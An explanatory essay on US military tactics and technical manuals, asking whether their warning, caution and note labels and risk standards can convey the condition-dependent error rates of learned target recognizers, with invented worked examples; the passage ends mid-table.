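# Warnings, Cautions and Limitations in Weapon Tactics Manuals, and Whether They Can Convey the Limits of Learned Target Recognizers

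## What are weapon tactics manuals, and what is a learned target recognizer?

A weapon tactics manual is an official publication on how to fight with a weapon, an aircraft, a ship or a vehicle. It is for crews who can already operate the equipment, and covers topics such as how to approach a defended target or how to divide a search between two aircraft. Its companion, the technical manual, explains how to operate, maintain and safely handle the same equipment. Both contain limitations, which are statements of what the equipment cannot do or what crews must not use it for. Some limitations appear in the ordinary text, while others carry one of three graded labels, "warning", "caution" and "note", which US manuals define mainly by what may be harmed if the reader ignores them.

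A learned target recognizer is software trained on example data to label objects in sensor data as types of target or as something else. Given an infrared picture of a road, it might label one vehicle a missile launcher and the next a lorry, and it sometimes confuses the two. How often it does so depends on the operating conditions, including the weather, the viewing angle, the background, the sensor and the variant of the target. Crews who rely on the labels need to know how these conditions affect the error rate, and armed forces have long put such information in manuals.

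### Technical manuals and tactics manuals

The division between the two kinds is clearest in American naval aviation. The U.S. Navy's 2008 instruction *Aviation-Series Naval Tactics, Techniques and Procedures Manuals and Naval Aviation Technical Information* gave naval aviators three primary references: a standard set of flying procedures, a technical volume for each aircraft type, and a tactics series.

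Naval Air Systems Command, the Navy's aircraft engineering organization, published the technical volumes. They had to include, where applicable, the authorized weapon loadings, fuze arming times, minimum safe release altitudes, and limitations of weapon and mission systems. These volumes were permanent flight clearances, so their limits defined what a crew was allowed to do. The Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center produced the tactics series from lessons learned, exercises, operational evaluations and threat analysis. Delegates from fleet squadrons decided what went into each tactics volume, building on the engineers' data. The managers of both programs had orders to avoid duplication and keep a "proper division of tactical and technical information".

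The division between engineers and tacticians works well for a minimum release altitude, which engineers calculate and tacticians plan around. The rate at which a recognizer mistakes lorries for launchers is harder to assign to either group. Engineers can measure it like any other property of the equipment, but it matters only through its effect on what a crew decides to do with a label, which is the tacticians' responsibility.

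The rest of the US forces divide their manuals in much the same way. In the surface fleet, the U.S. Navy's *Publications*, an undated and older information sheet for gunnery officers, put tactical publications in one group and the ordnance pamphlets of Naval Sea Systems Command in another. The pamphlets covered subjects such as ammunition, lubrication and barrel wear. The sheet described one of them, on clearing live ammunition from a gun, as "useless if it is read for the first time after a misfire occurs". The Army has technical manuals for operators and mechanics, and field manuals and techniques publications for tactics. The Air Force runs its flight manuals as a separate program. The U.S. Air Force's *Flight Manuals Program* (2020) assigns responsibility for it to an office of Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and supports equipment.

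Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Development* (2023), experts on each weapon system write the service's tactics, the 561st Weapons Squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada publishes them, and the director of operations of the relevant major command approves them. They appear in two numbered series, 3-1 and 3-3, which Air Mobility Command's *Weapons and Tactics Program* (2020) titles "Tactical Employment" and "Combat Aircraft Fundamentals". In the Navy, separate warfare development centers write tactics for their own communities. The Navy Warfare Development Center's *Calendar Year 2024 Strategic Guidance* (2024) describes an online library as the main way to get these tactics to the fleet.

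*New manual gives mobility crews 'go-to-war' guidance* (Fazzini, 2004), an Air Force news story, describes the first comprehensive tactics manual for cargo and tanker crews, who had until then relied on headquarters guidance, local pamphlets and word of mouth. Each aircraft type got a volume of 350 to 500 pages on performance, defensive systems and mission planning, written for everyone from the newest crew member to the most experienced instructor. The volume for the C-130 transport, for example, listed 11 ways to keep to a planned time over the target on a low-level route.

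Those 11 ways also show how a tactics manual differs in authority from a clearance. A clearance sets limits that a pilot must not break, such as a minimum release altitude, while the manual is meant for pilots to use with judgment, as when they choose one method over another. The U.S. Marine Corps order *Marine Corps Doctrine and Training Publications System* (2025) states that its publications are "authoritative but require judgment in application" and requires them to be free of ambiguity, opinion and factual error. Technical publications can be ranked more strictly. According to the U.S. Navy gunnery sheet, the safety precautions in the general handbook on ammunition afloat override the manual for the particular weapon, and crews must report any conflict between the two.

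Public evidence about weapon tactics manuals outside the United States is mostly indirect, though allies clearly share some vocabulary and books. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Supplement to the DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2012) defines "tactical doctrine" as the fundamental principles that guide the application of tactics, a definition it takes from NATO. The gunnery sheet includes Allied Tactical Publications among the books a ship carries.

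### Memoranda, bulletins and guides

A full manual usually takes a couple of years to write, according to one of the officers in Fazzini's story. New equipment and new threats arrive faster than that, so the services also issue shorter, more provisional documents.

The Navy's usual short document is the tactical memorandum. According to a U.S. Navy budget exhibit for fiscal year 2009, the numbered fleets decide which gaps in tactics matter most, contractors or Navy laboratories develop a memorandum for each, units use it at sea, and its content goes into doctrine if it passes validation. Public sources give little definition of the tactical memorandum, and the Navy's 2012 dictionary has no entry for it. Short documents are sometimes used alongside full manuals. The U.S. Navy's *Battle Orders*, a slide from an older officers' course, lists a standing tactical note on weapon postures with the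 ship-class tactical manuals as material for a captain's own battle orders.

By contrast, the Marine Corps no longer issues the interim publications it once used to introduce emerging doctrine quickly. According to its 2025 order, which records this change, old ones had to be converted into regular publications or archived by the end of fiscal year 2024.

Tactical bulletins rank lower still. They come from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), which the US services run jointly. They collect methods that units have worked out themselves and that no manual yet covers. ALSSA's *Latest Tactical Bulletin* (2026) states that the bulletins are for training and exercises only, are not approved doctrine, and are "not authoritative". They use notes, cautions and warnings to mark risks and possible conflicts with doctrine, so a reader may find the familiar labels in a document that nobody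 has to follow.

"Employment guide" is a looser term that includes the operational tactics guide and the tactical pocket guide. The Navy's 2008 instruction made its operational test force responsible for the operational tactics guide. The force tests new equipment under conditions resembling combat, so its guide is often the first tactical text by anyone who has watched the equipment fail. Both the tactics series and the technical volumes were to draw on it. When the Navy planned to move its aviation manuals to digital form, it kept the pocket guide on paper.

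A finished manual can still be provisional. The U.S. Navy's *SMWDC, LCS Experts Finalize Comprehensive Tactical Guidance for Platform* (2018) announced the completion of a tactics manual for the Littoral Combat Ship, a warship with a deliberately small crew, but the manual had yet to be validated at sea. Teams of engineers and tacticians wrote it over a series of working groups, aiming for text that a few busy people could act on quickly. One ship's commanding officer valued the work for "defining our theoretical limits".

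### What outsiders can read

Most tactics manuals are closed to the public because an opponent who learns where a weapon fails can also learn how to make it fail. A crew can use the limitation "performs poorly against launchers under netting" to judge when to rely on their weapon, but an opponent who reads it can cover launchers with netting.

Access to these manuals is restricted to different degrees. The Navy's 2008 scheme had separate numbers for classified manuals, unclassified manuals, pocket guides and another classified type marked non-releasable. Even unclassified manuals are not necessarily public. The gunnery sheet required controlled distribution for tactical publications in general, with a librarian aboard each ship and a written record every time a copy changed hands. ALSSA offers its February 2026 bulletin on joint strike teams to Americans, close intelligence allies and NATO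 members, and keeps an October 2025 bulletin on air-to-air missiles on the US military's secret network.

The U.S. Marine Corps, however, tells its writers to make publications publicly releasable as far as they can, and to put any restricted content in an appendix or supplement. This gives outsiders only limited help, because principles can go in the open part but measured performance is the sort of content that ends up in the supplement.

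Some of the other manuals become public as they age. The U.S. Navy's *War Instructions* (1944), once confidential, is now on the Navy's history website, including its sections on chasing an enemy after a day engagement and on rescuing survivors from disabled ships. Released manuals show how military writers phrase a limit, where on the page they put it, and what they leave to the reader's judgment, but not what crews read today. For equipment now in service, the public record consists mostly of titles, publishing rules and occasional news stories, which aren't enough to determine whether any current tactics manual already has a page on a learned recognizer.

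### How a recognizer produces a label

Developers train a recognizer on labelled examples instead of programming in a description of what a launcher looks like. They collect a large number of sensor images, and people label each one with the object it shows, such as a launcher, lorry, tank or bus. The recognizer is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic containing up to many millions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in an image as a grid of brightness values, performs a series of multiplications and additions on them, and produces a score. For a recognizer that looks only for launchers, the score might run from 0 to 1, with high values for objects that resemble the launchers in the training examples.

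At the start, the adjustable numbers are arbitrary, and so are the scores. Training software compares each score with the right answer, shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. The developers then hold the numbers fixed and test the result on images not used in training.

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn scores into labels. The recognizer labels an object a launcher if its score is at or above that threshold. The idea is older than machine learning. The U.S. Navy dictionary defines a threshold as the level that target noise or echoes must exceed to count as valid.

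The recognizer can make two kinds of error. It can miss a real launcher, or it can call a lorry a launcher. In an invented example, testers show it 100 launchers and 100 lorries with the threshold at 0.5, and 90 of the launchers and 20 of the lorries score at least that much. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the recognizer labels as targets, here 90%. The false-call rate is the share of non-targets that it labels as targets, here 20%. The share of its calls that are correct is a separate figure, which also depends on how common launchers are among the vehicles in view.

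The same 200 scores give different rates at other thresholds:

| Threshold | Launchers labelled launcher | Launchers missed | Lorries labelled launcher | Detection rate | False-call rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 45 | 97% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 90% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 5 | 70% | 5% |

The trade-off arises because the scores of launchers and lorries overlap. Twenty launchers and 15 lorries score between 0.5 and 0.8, and a threshold cannot separate them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 stops the recognizer from labelling the 15 lorries as launchers, but it also misses the 20 launchers. Lowering it to 0.3 finds 7 more launchers but mislabels 25 more lorries. The best setting depends on how bad it is to leave a launcher free to fire compared with attacking a lorry and its driver, and testing the software cannot settle that comparison.

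The crew does not choose the operating conditions, and a change in them can make one error rate worse without improving the other. Suppose the enemy drapes netting over the launchers, which lowers every launcher's score by 0.3 and leaves the lorries' scores unchanged. With the threshold still at 0.5, only the 70 launchers that used to score at least 0.8 now reach it. The detection rate drops from 90% to 70%, while the false-call rate stays at 20%. Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, because the crew would have to set it at 0.2 to find 90 launchers again, and at least 45 of the lorries would then count as launchers too. The crew may see no change on the display, because a netted launcher that the recognizer misses looks like any other unlabelled vehicle.

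The table's figures also change when developers retrain the recognizer, because retraining changes its adjustable numbers. The 200 vehicles get new scores, and every row has to be measured again.

The text of a manual, by contrast, stays the same until someone issues a change. The sentence "The recognizer detects 90% of launchers" would be true of this invented system only at one threshold, for launchers without netting, and in one version of the software. The question is whether any warning, caution or other limitation in a manual can tell a crew what they need to know about equipment when claims about its performance hold only under such specific conditions.

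## What do "warning", "caution" and "note" mean, and what do they leave out?

The three graded labels have formal definitions, which vary between manuals. *Introduction to NATOPS & T-45A Configuration* (2003), a Navy course text on a training jet's flight manual, gives a typical set. A warning covers any procedure, practice or condition that could injure or kill someone "if not carefully observed or followed". A caution has the same definition, but for damage to equipment. A note covers anything "essential to emphasize", whether or not ignoring it would do harm.

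Naval aircraft mechanics use almost identical definitions, according to *Appendix I Glossary*, an undated list of maintenance terms. The U.S. Navy's *Safety Summary*, from the front of its diving manual, defines a warning the same way but defines a caution more broadly, adding loss of mission effectiveness and long-term health hazards. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-38784A*, a 2011 style standard for technical manuals in all the services, included mission effectiveness, but not health, in its definition of a caution.

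| What ignoring a caution could lead to | Damage to equipment | Loss of mission effectiveness | Long-term harm to health |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Introduction to NATOPS & T-45A Configuration* | Yes | No | No |
| *Appendix I Glossary* | Yes | No | No |
| U.S. Navy diving manual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Defense style standard, revision A | Yes | Yes | No |

The mission-effectiveness column matters most for a recognizer. Suppose it misses a launcher under netting, and the launcher drives away. Nobody is hurt and no equipment is damaged, but the mission has failed. Under the two aviation definitions, the strongest label for this weakness is a note, which a writer might also use for a minor reminder about paperwork. Under the other two definitions, it is a caution.

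Tactics writers use the same labels, as ALSSA does in its bulletins. The definitions of "caution" in restricted tactics manuals are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a failed mission counts as a harm in these manuals, which are the ones most concerned with missions.

### The drafting rules

The Department of Defense (2020) issued the current version of the style standard, revision B, in November of that year. It covers technical manuals and changes to them. The previous version, revision A, required writers to keep warnings, cautions and notes short and to use them only for important or critical information. A warning or caution had to state the hazard and its result, or the reason for the instruction, unless these were obvious. Writers could phrase it as a command or a prohibition. If a paragraph needed several labels, warnings came first, then cautions, then notes. A warning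 about a dangerous procedure belongs before the procedure, so that the reader sees it in time.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-87268D* sets the order of the text inside the box for electronic manuals. The writer gives the nature of the hazard, then the steps to avoid it, then the location of its source, then the consequences of ignoring it, unless these are obvious. The language must be simple and "non-exaggerated". The box must also contain everything the reader needs to reduce the hazard, so that they don't have to look anything up.

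This order suits a warning about a hydraulic line. An invented entry might read: "Fluid is under high pressure. Release pressure before loosening the fitting behind the pump. Escaping fluid can pierce skin." The order is harder to follow in a warning about a recognizer that labels some lorries as launchers. The writer can name the hazard, tell the crew to check each vehicle by eye, and state that a mistake could kill a driver. But the error has no physical location, as the fitting does. The nearest equivalent is a set of operating conditions, such as dusk, a steep viewing angle or a lorry with a long tubular load, and the error rate may differ in each.

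Listing the conditions would make the box long, and moving them to a table could break the rule against sending the reader elsewhere. A writer can still put the table in the ordinary text, but it would not have the emphasis that the label gives.

Manuals may also repeat warnings away from the steps they apply to. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-38784A* required a safety summary in the front matter of every Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy technical manual with warnings or cautions, and the Army put its version inside the front cover. The summary in the U.S. Navy diving manual lists every specific warning and caution in the book, with page references. Such a list works for "release pressure before loosening the fitting", which applies wherever it is printed. But a reader of the summary will not know which sensor, target or software version "unreliable at dusk" refers to unless the warning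 includes those details.

### Shall, should and may

Manuals also define certain verbs to show how far the reader can depart from the text. In the U.S. Navy diving manual, "shall" makes a procedure mandatory, "should" recommends it, and "may" and "need not" leave it to the reader's discretion. "Will" indicates only the future, never a requirement. The *Introduction to NATOPS & T-45A Configuration* defines "shall", "should", "may" and "need not" the same way.

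The choice of verb is separate from the choice of label. "The crew shall confirm each launcher by eye before firing" and "the crew should confirm each launcher by eye before firing" could both appear under the word "warning", because firing on a lorry misidentified as a launcher would kill its driver in either case. Only "shall" removes the crew's choice. A tactics writer may find the verb harder to choose than the label, because the manual's readers are supposed to use judgment.

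These definitions also reserve "may" for permission, though the writer of a recognizer entry would naturally use it to describe errors. In ordinary English, "the recognizer may label a lorry as a launcher" means that this sometimes happens. Few readers would think the Navy was permitting the software to make mistakes, but they also couldn't tell from the sentence whether to expect one mistake a year or one an hour. The manuals' own definitions of a warning use "may" in its everyday sense, for harm that "may result".

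### Severity without probability

Manuals have scales for how severe a harm would be and how binding an instruction is, but none for how likely the harm is. A warning is used where ignoring the text "may" or "could" lead to injury or death. Both words apply whether the danger kills one in ten of the readers who ignore the text or one in ten million.

For most hazards in a technical manual, leaving out the accident rate probably does not matter much. Releasing the pressure in a hydraulic line takes a minute and removes the hazard, so a mechanic should do it whether accidents are common or rare.

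A crew hunting launchers risks more by checking a vehicle by eye. The check takes time, in which a real launcher can fire or drive off, and it may mean flying closer to whatever is defending it. How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on how often the labels are wrong. The word "warning" means that a mistake could kill someone, which the crew already knows, but it doesn't give that error rate.

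Makers of civilian machinery use signal words that convey a little about the probability of harm. In *Safety signal words*, by the industrial equipment manufacturer Atlas Copco, "danger" marks a situation that will cause death or serious injury if the reader does not avoid it, and "warning" marks one that could. "Caution" covers minor or moderate injury, and "notice" covers matters unrelated to injury. Interactive Training Systems' *Safety Precautions* tells writers to judge both severity and probability, and says that using "danger" for moderate or unlikely hazards can weaken the word.

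"Will" and "could" form a crude scale that is little use for conveying an error rate of 5%, but it does let a civilian writer reserve the top label for near-certain harm. In the military scheme the top label is "warning", which covers both near-certain and remote risks of death. "Caution" also has different meanings in the two schemes, since it concerns harm to people in the civilian one and mostly damage to equipment in the military one.

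### How safety engineers grade the same hazards

The engineers who design the equipment do use probability. Their standard for managing hazards from design through disposal, MIL-STD-882E (Department of Defense, 2012), defines risk as the combination of a mishap's severity and its probability.

There are four severity categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal begins at a lost working day or $100,000, and anything less is Negligible. Engineers then choose one of six probability levels and read the risk from a matrix:

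| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The levels have verbal descriptions, such as "likely to occur often in the life of an item" for Frequent, but the Department of Defense generally prefers measured rates where representative ones exist. Improbable generally means less than one in a million. The standard also defines event risk, which applies to a particular hardware and software configuration during a particular test or fielding. One system may need several such assessments in its life, which suits retrained software much better than a label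 printed once.

Written warnings have a low place in this system. The standard lists the ways to control a hazard in decreasing order of effectiveness:

1. Choose a design that eliminates the hazard.
2. Alter the design to reduce the severity or probability of a mishap.
3. Add an engineered feature or device that interrupts the mishap.
4. Add a device that detects the danger and alerts people to it.
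5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, including written warnings and cautions.

Program managers should avoid relying on the fifth method alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a reference page that cites an Air Force safety handbook from 2000, gives a stricter rule. A written warning or caution may not be the only control for a hazard in the two worst categories without a specific waiver. Engineers also cannot record a hazard as Eliminated because of anything in a manual. MIL-STD-882E says that "no amount of doctrine, training, warning, caution" or protective equipment can achieve that.

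So engineers may well have estimated the probability of a mishap that a crew knows about only from a warning. The estimate goes into a hazard tracking system that both the contractor and the government can see. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. The drafting rules for the labels don't require writers to give the crew the estimate.

The standard is still current, and its latest version is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1 Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a revision would follow if officials approved one. The Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules from May 2026, still refers to 882E.

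### A lorry mistaken for a launcher

Suppose a recognizer misidentifies a civilian lorry as a launcher, the crew fires, and the driver dies. Should the manual have described this possibility in a warning, a caution or a note?

The answer seems to be a warning under the two aviation definitions, because they don't restrict whose "injury or death" counts. The U.S. Navy diving manual defines a warning in terms of injury to or death of "personnel", which in a military manual normally means the armed forces' own people. Read strictly, that definition leaves out the driver. The writer would then have to use a caution, because the crew has wasted a missile and the real launcher is still free, and the driver's death would get the same label as a damaged pump.

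Most writers would presumably ignore the strict reading and print a warning, and they would be right to. But the narrow wording probably reflects the labels' purpose, which was to protect the people using the equipment. A diving manual protects divers, and a badly loosened fitting usually endangers the person loosening it. With a recognizer, the person most at risk from a false call may be someone other than the manual's reader, who never receives a copy.

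The manual also has to describe the error in terms of something a crew can act on. Each definition concerns a procedure, practice or condition that causes harm if the reader fails to observe it, but a crew can follow every instruction and the software may still mislabel the lorry. The crew does control whether to fire on the label alone. That practice could easily carry a warning under the aviation definitions, and the manual could use "shall" to forbid it.

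In 2012 the Department of Defense's safety standard already required engineers to consider effects on "the public" when they looked for hazards. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Change 1, the standard's latest change, added a definition of civilian harm that includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects from military operations during hostilities. It also added civilian harm mitigation to the requirements that a program must identify and pass on to its contractors. The policy behind the change called for features such as a planned way to abort a weapon after launch.

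The definition extends to the resources on which civilian life depends, and *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) gives fuel and medicine as examples. The severity categories measure that kind of loss poorly, and Hales does not list a new set among the changes. If a missile destroyed an unoccupied $80,000 lorry full of medicine and hurt nobody, the direct loss would count as Negligible, regardless of what happened at the hospital waiting for the medicine.

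The driver's death is easier to grade. It is Catastrophic, and the risk then depends on probability. The 0.8 threshold in the earlier invented example gave a false-call rate of 5%. Suppose an aircraft passes 100 lorries on each mission, the crew checks every labelled vehicle by eye, and the check fails to catch one false call in 1,000. Over 2,000 missions, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

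0.05 × 100 × 0.001 × 2,000 = 10.

Ten deaths in the life of one aircraft is Probable at least, and the risk is High. Another aircraft carries the same software but uses it on only 10 missions, over desert where it meets one lorry each time. Its expected number is

0.05 × 1 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.0005,

or about one chance in 2,000 over its whole life. That fits the description of Remote, "unlikely, but possible", and the risk is Serious. The crews of both aircraft would read the same warning, although the expected number of deaths differs by a factor of 20,000.

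The second crew faces an error that is grave but rare. The writer cannot honestly label it a caution, because the labels are defined by the severity of the harm, and the harm here is death. A warning is correct, but if every unlikely cause of death gets one, the label loses force, as civilian machinery makers feared would happen with "danger". Whether readers notice the difference between the labels at all is a separate question. The writer could state in the warning how often the error occurs. The drafting rules do not forbid this, but the fixed order for electronic manuals has no place for it.

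Nuclear weapons manuals offer another way to mark steps that prevent a rare disaster. Under revision A of the style standard, writers put a special symbol on procedures that keep a nuclear weapon safe, for example from an accidental control signal. The symbol could apply to a whole manual, a chapter or a single step, with an instruction at the front to follow the marked text exactly as written. This gave one kind of harm its own category without adding to the ordinary warnings. A similar symbol could mark steps that protect civilians, although crews would learn no more about probability from it than from the word "warning".

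The safety standard ranks engineering changes above a written warning. Engineers could raise the recognizer's threshold, block the weapon until a second sensor agrees, or have the display alert the crew when conditions fall outside those of the tests. These changes have drawbacks, however. A higher threshold, for example, makes the recognizer miss more launchers, and a missed launcher can also kill people. Engineers would have to assess both missed launchers and false identifications as hazards, each with its own probability, and the manual would still have to cover any remaining risk.

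## Have military manuals stated error rates that depend on conditions before?

Besides graded labels, military manuals express limitations as fixed values, descriptive paragraphs, tables and graphs, and procedures that make sense only because the equipment has a weakness. Some tables give probabilities that change with conditions, and these are the closest precedent for a table of recognizer errors.

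### Limits without a label

The U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps' *Mine Warfare* (1996), an overview for commanders and their staffs, has examples of all four forms. The fixed values are the simplest. A helicopter tows one of the mine-hunting sonars at 7 to 20 knots, and one team of trained marine mammals can find practice mines down to 500 feet. Crews can check a speed or a depth on an instrument. Tactics manuals, like technical manuals, can contain hard limits of this kind. For example, *Mine Warfare* names an aircraft's tactical manual as the final authority on which mines the aircraft can carry.

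A fixed value works less well when performance declines gradually. If a recognizer finds 90% of launchers at 5 kilometres and 80% at 6, it has no natural maximum range, and a writer who prints one decides for the crew how many missed launchers are acceptable.

Descriptive paragraphs leave that decision to the reader, often with little to base it on. *Mine Warfare* reports that aircraft crews had "some success" finding drifting mines with radar, but says the method is not dependable. A commander reading this would know not to rely on radar but couldn't tell whether it finds one mine in two or one in twenty.

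Description works better when the reason for an error helps the reader recognize it. Air defence crews identify aircraft partly by sending a coded radio signal, to which a friendly aircraft's transponder sends the correct reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply does not prove that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and an airliner cannot reply to a military code. A crew who know these reasons can consider whether an aircraft that did not reply could have done so.

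Silence can be weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, even when transponders rarely fail. In an invented example, 100 friendly aircraft and 2 hostile ones fly past a battery, and 95% of the friendly aircraft reply. Five friendly aircraft and both hostile ones stay silent, so a crew that treated silence as proof of hostility would be wrong about five of the seven.

*Mine Warfare* has a table of environmental effects on minefields. The rows are factors such as background noise, burial and currents, and the columns are the ways a mine senses a ship. Noise from rain, waves and marine life makes acoustic mines less effective, so the planner should adjust the mines' sensitivity. The same noise has little or no effect on magnetic mines.

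This matrix is a fairly close precedent for recognizers, because a mine that responds to sound, magnetism or pressure also uses sensor data to detect passing targets. It can miss a ship or fire when no target is there. Heavy swell, or a current that rolls the mine along a hard seabed, can set off a sensitive magnetic sensor. Planners choose the sensitivity, much as someone chooses a recognizer's threshold, and may have to wait up to three days for the mines to settle before the field becomes active. So thirty years ago a tactics manual already described in words how conditions affect the errors of an automatic target detector, but it gave no error rates.

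A procedure can account for a sensor's limits without stating them. When a sonar operator cannot confidently rule out that an object is a mine, the procedure is to treat it as minelike until a diver or a remotely operated camera shows otherwise, because sonar cannot always distinguish a mine from a rock and a wasted dive does less harm than a sunk ship. If a crew were unsure about a vehicle on a road, the default should be the opposite, since firing on every doubtful lorry would kill civilian drivers.

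Mine forces also follow a general rule to hunt mines when conditions permit and to sweep when hunting is not feasible. Sweeping means dragging gear through the water to cut the mines' cables or set off the mines. The U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps explain this rule by noting that a hunting ship detects a mine before coming within range of the mine's sensors, while a sweeping ship has to pass over the mine or close by it. A bare rule would be quicker to read, but the reason helps a reader judge whether the rule still applies with a new sonar or in unusually muddy water.

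### The Navy's chapters on combat system limitations

The Navy once required a volume on the capabilities and limitations of a warship's combat system, which is its sensors, weapons and computers working together. Naval Sea Systems Command's *Combat System Technical Operations Manual (CSTOM) Requirements* (2002), numbered MIL-DTL-24784/3B, specified a technical manual in four volumes. The last was for senior combat system personnel and covered capabilities and limitations against expected threats "under various environmental conditions and states of readiness".

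*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* required writers to begin by defining groups of threats and a set of operating environments, including weather, visibility, sea state, land background and electromagnetic emissions. Every later statement of performance had to refer to these. Writers then had to describe how well the ship could counter each group of air threats in clear and cluttered environments, in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation, and do much the same for submarines and surface ships. They also had to describe what the ship could still do with selected equipment out of action, and the effects of crew fatigue. They had to use as many charts, graphs and matrices as they could, and explain each one in the text.

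The later chapters were more detailed. For sonar, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* called for drawings of the expected detection range in a variety of water conditions, which can change within a day. The U.S. Navy dictionary has an entry for the "afternoon effect", in which the sun warms the surface water, bending sound downwards and shortening the range of a sonar near the surface. For search radar, the writer had to cover clear conditions, enemy jamming, and interference from weather, waves and land.

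The chapter on processing threats comes closest to covering target recognizers. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* required a table showing the accuracy of radar, optical, sonar and other data, and the conditions in which one source was more accurate than another. Writers had to explain the limits caused by incomplete or unreliable data, and specify the software configuration where it mattered. They also had to cover automatic threat identification. Another chapter covered automatic and manual ways of ranking threats and assigning weapons to them.

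However, the paragraph on identification did not require error rates. Writers had to describe the merits of each way of identifying a threat and tabulate how long each typically took. A writer could comply by stating, to use invented figures, that automatic identification took 4 seconds and manual identification took 40. A captain would then know which was faster, but not which was safer to rely on. The same chapter did call for the system's limitations in identifying particular categories of threat. Writers could include error rates there, but they could also comply by describing the limitations without numbers.

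As in naval aviation, engineering and tactics were kept separate. The volume had to keep to technical matters and could not recommend how to use the system tactically, except where necessary to demonstrate what the system could do. Yet one of its purposes was to help officers develop doctrine for their own ship. Under the same rule, engineers would publish a recognizer's error rate for each set of conditions and leave tactical advice to tacticians, though the crew might then have to combine information from two books.

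This scheme made little use of graded labels (dangers, warnings and cautions). *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* explains that the manuals normally left operating and test procedures to other documents. Writers had to include the labels when they added such procedures to fill a gap. The Navy therefore had a place for detailed, condition-dependent limitations that was largely separate from its warnings.

MIL-DTL-24784/3B is no longer in force. EverySpec's *MIL DTL*, a catalogue of military specifications, lists two notices to it from 2007 and names MIL-DTL-24784/22 as its replacement. *MIL-DTL-24784-22 Base Document* (US Military Specs/Standards/Handbooks, 2007) came out on 3 November 2007, the date of the second notice. The Navy revised the replacement in *MIL-DTL-24784-22 Revision A* (2017) and validated it in *MIL-DTL-24784-22 Revision A Notice 1* (2023), which a standards shop lists as current.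 The replacement still covers combat system manuals, along with manuals for ship machinery, electronics and weapons. Its published scope does not show whether it kept the chapters on limitations.

### Tables that give probabilities

Navy officers have a standard term for at least one probability that depends on conditions. The U.S. Navy dictionary defines "acoustic advantage" as a situation in which a ship is more likely to detect an opponent first than to be detected first, and the definition calls for a percentage.

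Artillery firing tables are the plainest example of printed probabilities. Shells from the same gun, aimed the same way, do not all land in the same place. For each range, a firing table gives a probable error, which is a distance measured along the line of fire. Half the rounds will fall within one probable error of the average point of impact, about 82% within two, 96% within three and more than 99% within four. Ordnance engineers determine the probable error by firing many rounds in controlled conditions and measuring the spread.

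A gunner looks up the range, reads off the probable error and works out the rest. In this invented example, only the first two columns would appear in a firing table:

| Range | Probable error | Rounds within 20 m of the average point | Rounds within 80 m of the average point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 20 m | 50% | 99% |
| 15 km | 40 m | 26% | 82% |

Suppose the target is a bridge that extends 20 metres either side of the average point of impact, along the line of fire. A battery at 10 kilometres needs about 20 rounds to land 10 within the length of the bridge, and a battery at 15 kilometres needs about 38. The same row of the table also gives the risk to friendly troops 80 metres short of the bridge. At 10 kilometres, fewer than 1 round in 200 would fall at least that far short, while at 15 kilometres about 9% would. The table sets no limit on this risk, so the battery commander has to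 decide whether 9% is acceptable.

Even this table covers only part of the error. Probable error describes the spread around the average point of impact, which may itself be well away from the target if the gunners have the wrong wind or map position. A gunner who didn't know that the figure leaves out these errors could take "20 metres" to be the likely distance from the target, and would then be overconfident.

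A table for a weapon-locating radar, which tracks a shell in flight and calculates its path back to the gun, needs at least one more variable. Range matters because the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a shell twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the signal. The type of projectile matters too, since some reflect more of the signal and some fly in higher arcs. A table could list ranges down the side and projectiles across the top, with the probability of locating the gun in each cell. Engineers could calculate the entries from the physics of the radar and check some with live firing.

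If a cell gave a 50% chance for each shell, a staff officer could work out the chance of locating a gun that fires three:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

The calculation assumes that the radar's chance of detecting one shell doesn't depend on whether it detected the others. If a hill hides the lower part of every shell's path, the radar may miss all three for the same reason.

Mine hunting is harder to fit into a table. The seabed largely determines how much unwanted echo and clutter a sonar picks up, according to the National Academies, which distinguish bottoms such as hard rock, firm sand and soft mud. Sonar operators find objects on the seabed by their echoes and shadows. As Earls, in *New Bottom Roughness Calculation from Multibeam Echo Sounders for Mine Warfare*, points out, the seabed is also full of craters, gullies, seaweed and rocks. A planner with a table of detection rates by seabed type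 could look up the rate for one pass of the sonar and calculate how many passes the ship needs. If *p* is the chance of detecting a mine in one pass, the chance of detecting it in *n* passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With invented rates, and a goal of finding at least 95% of the mines, the results are:

| Seabed | Mines detected in one pass | Passes needed | Mines detected in that many passes |
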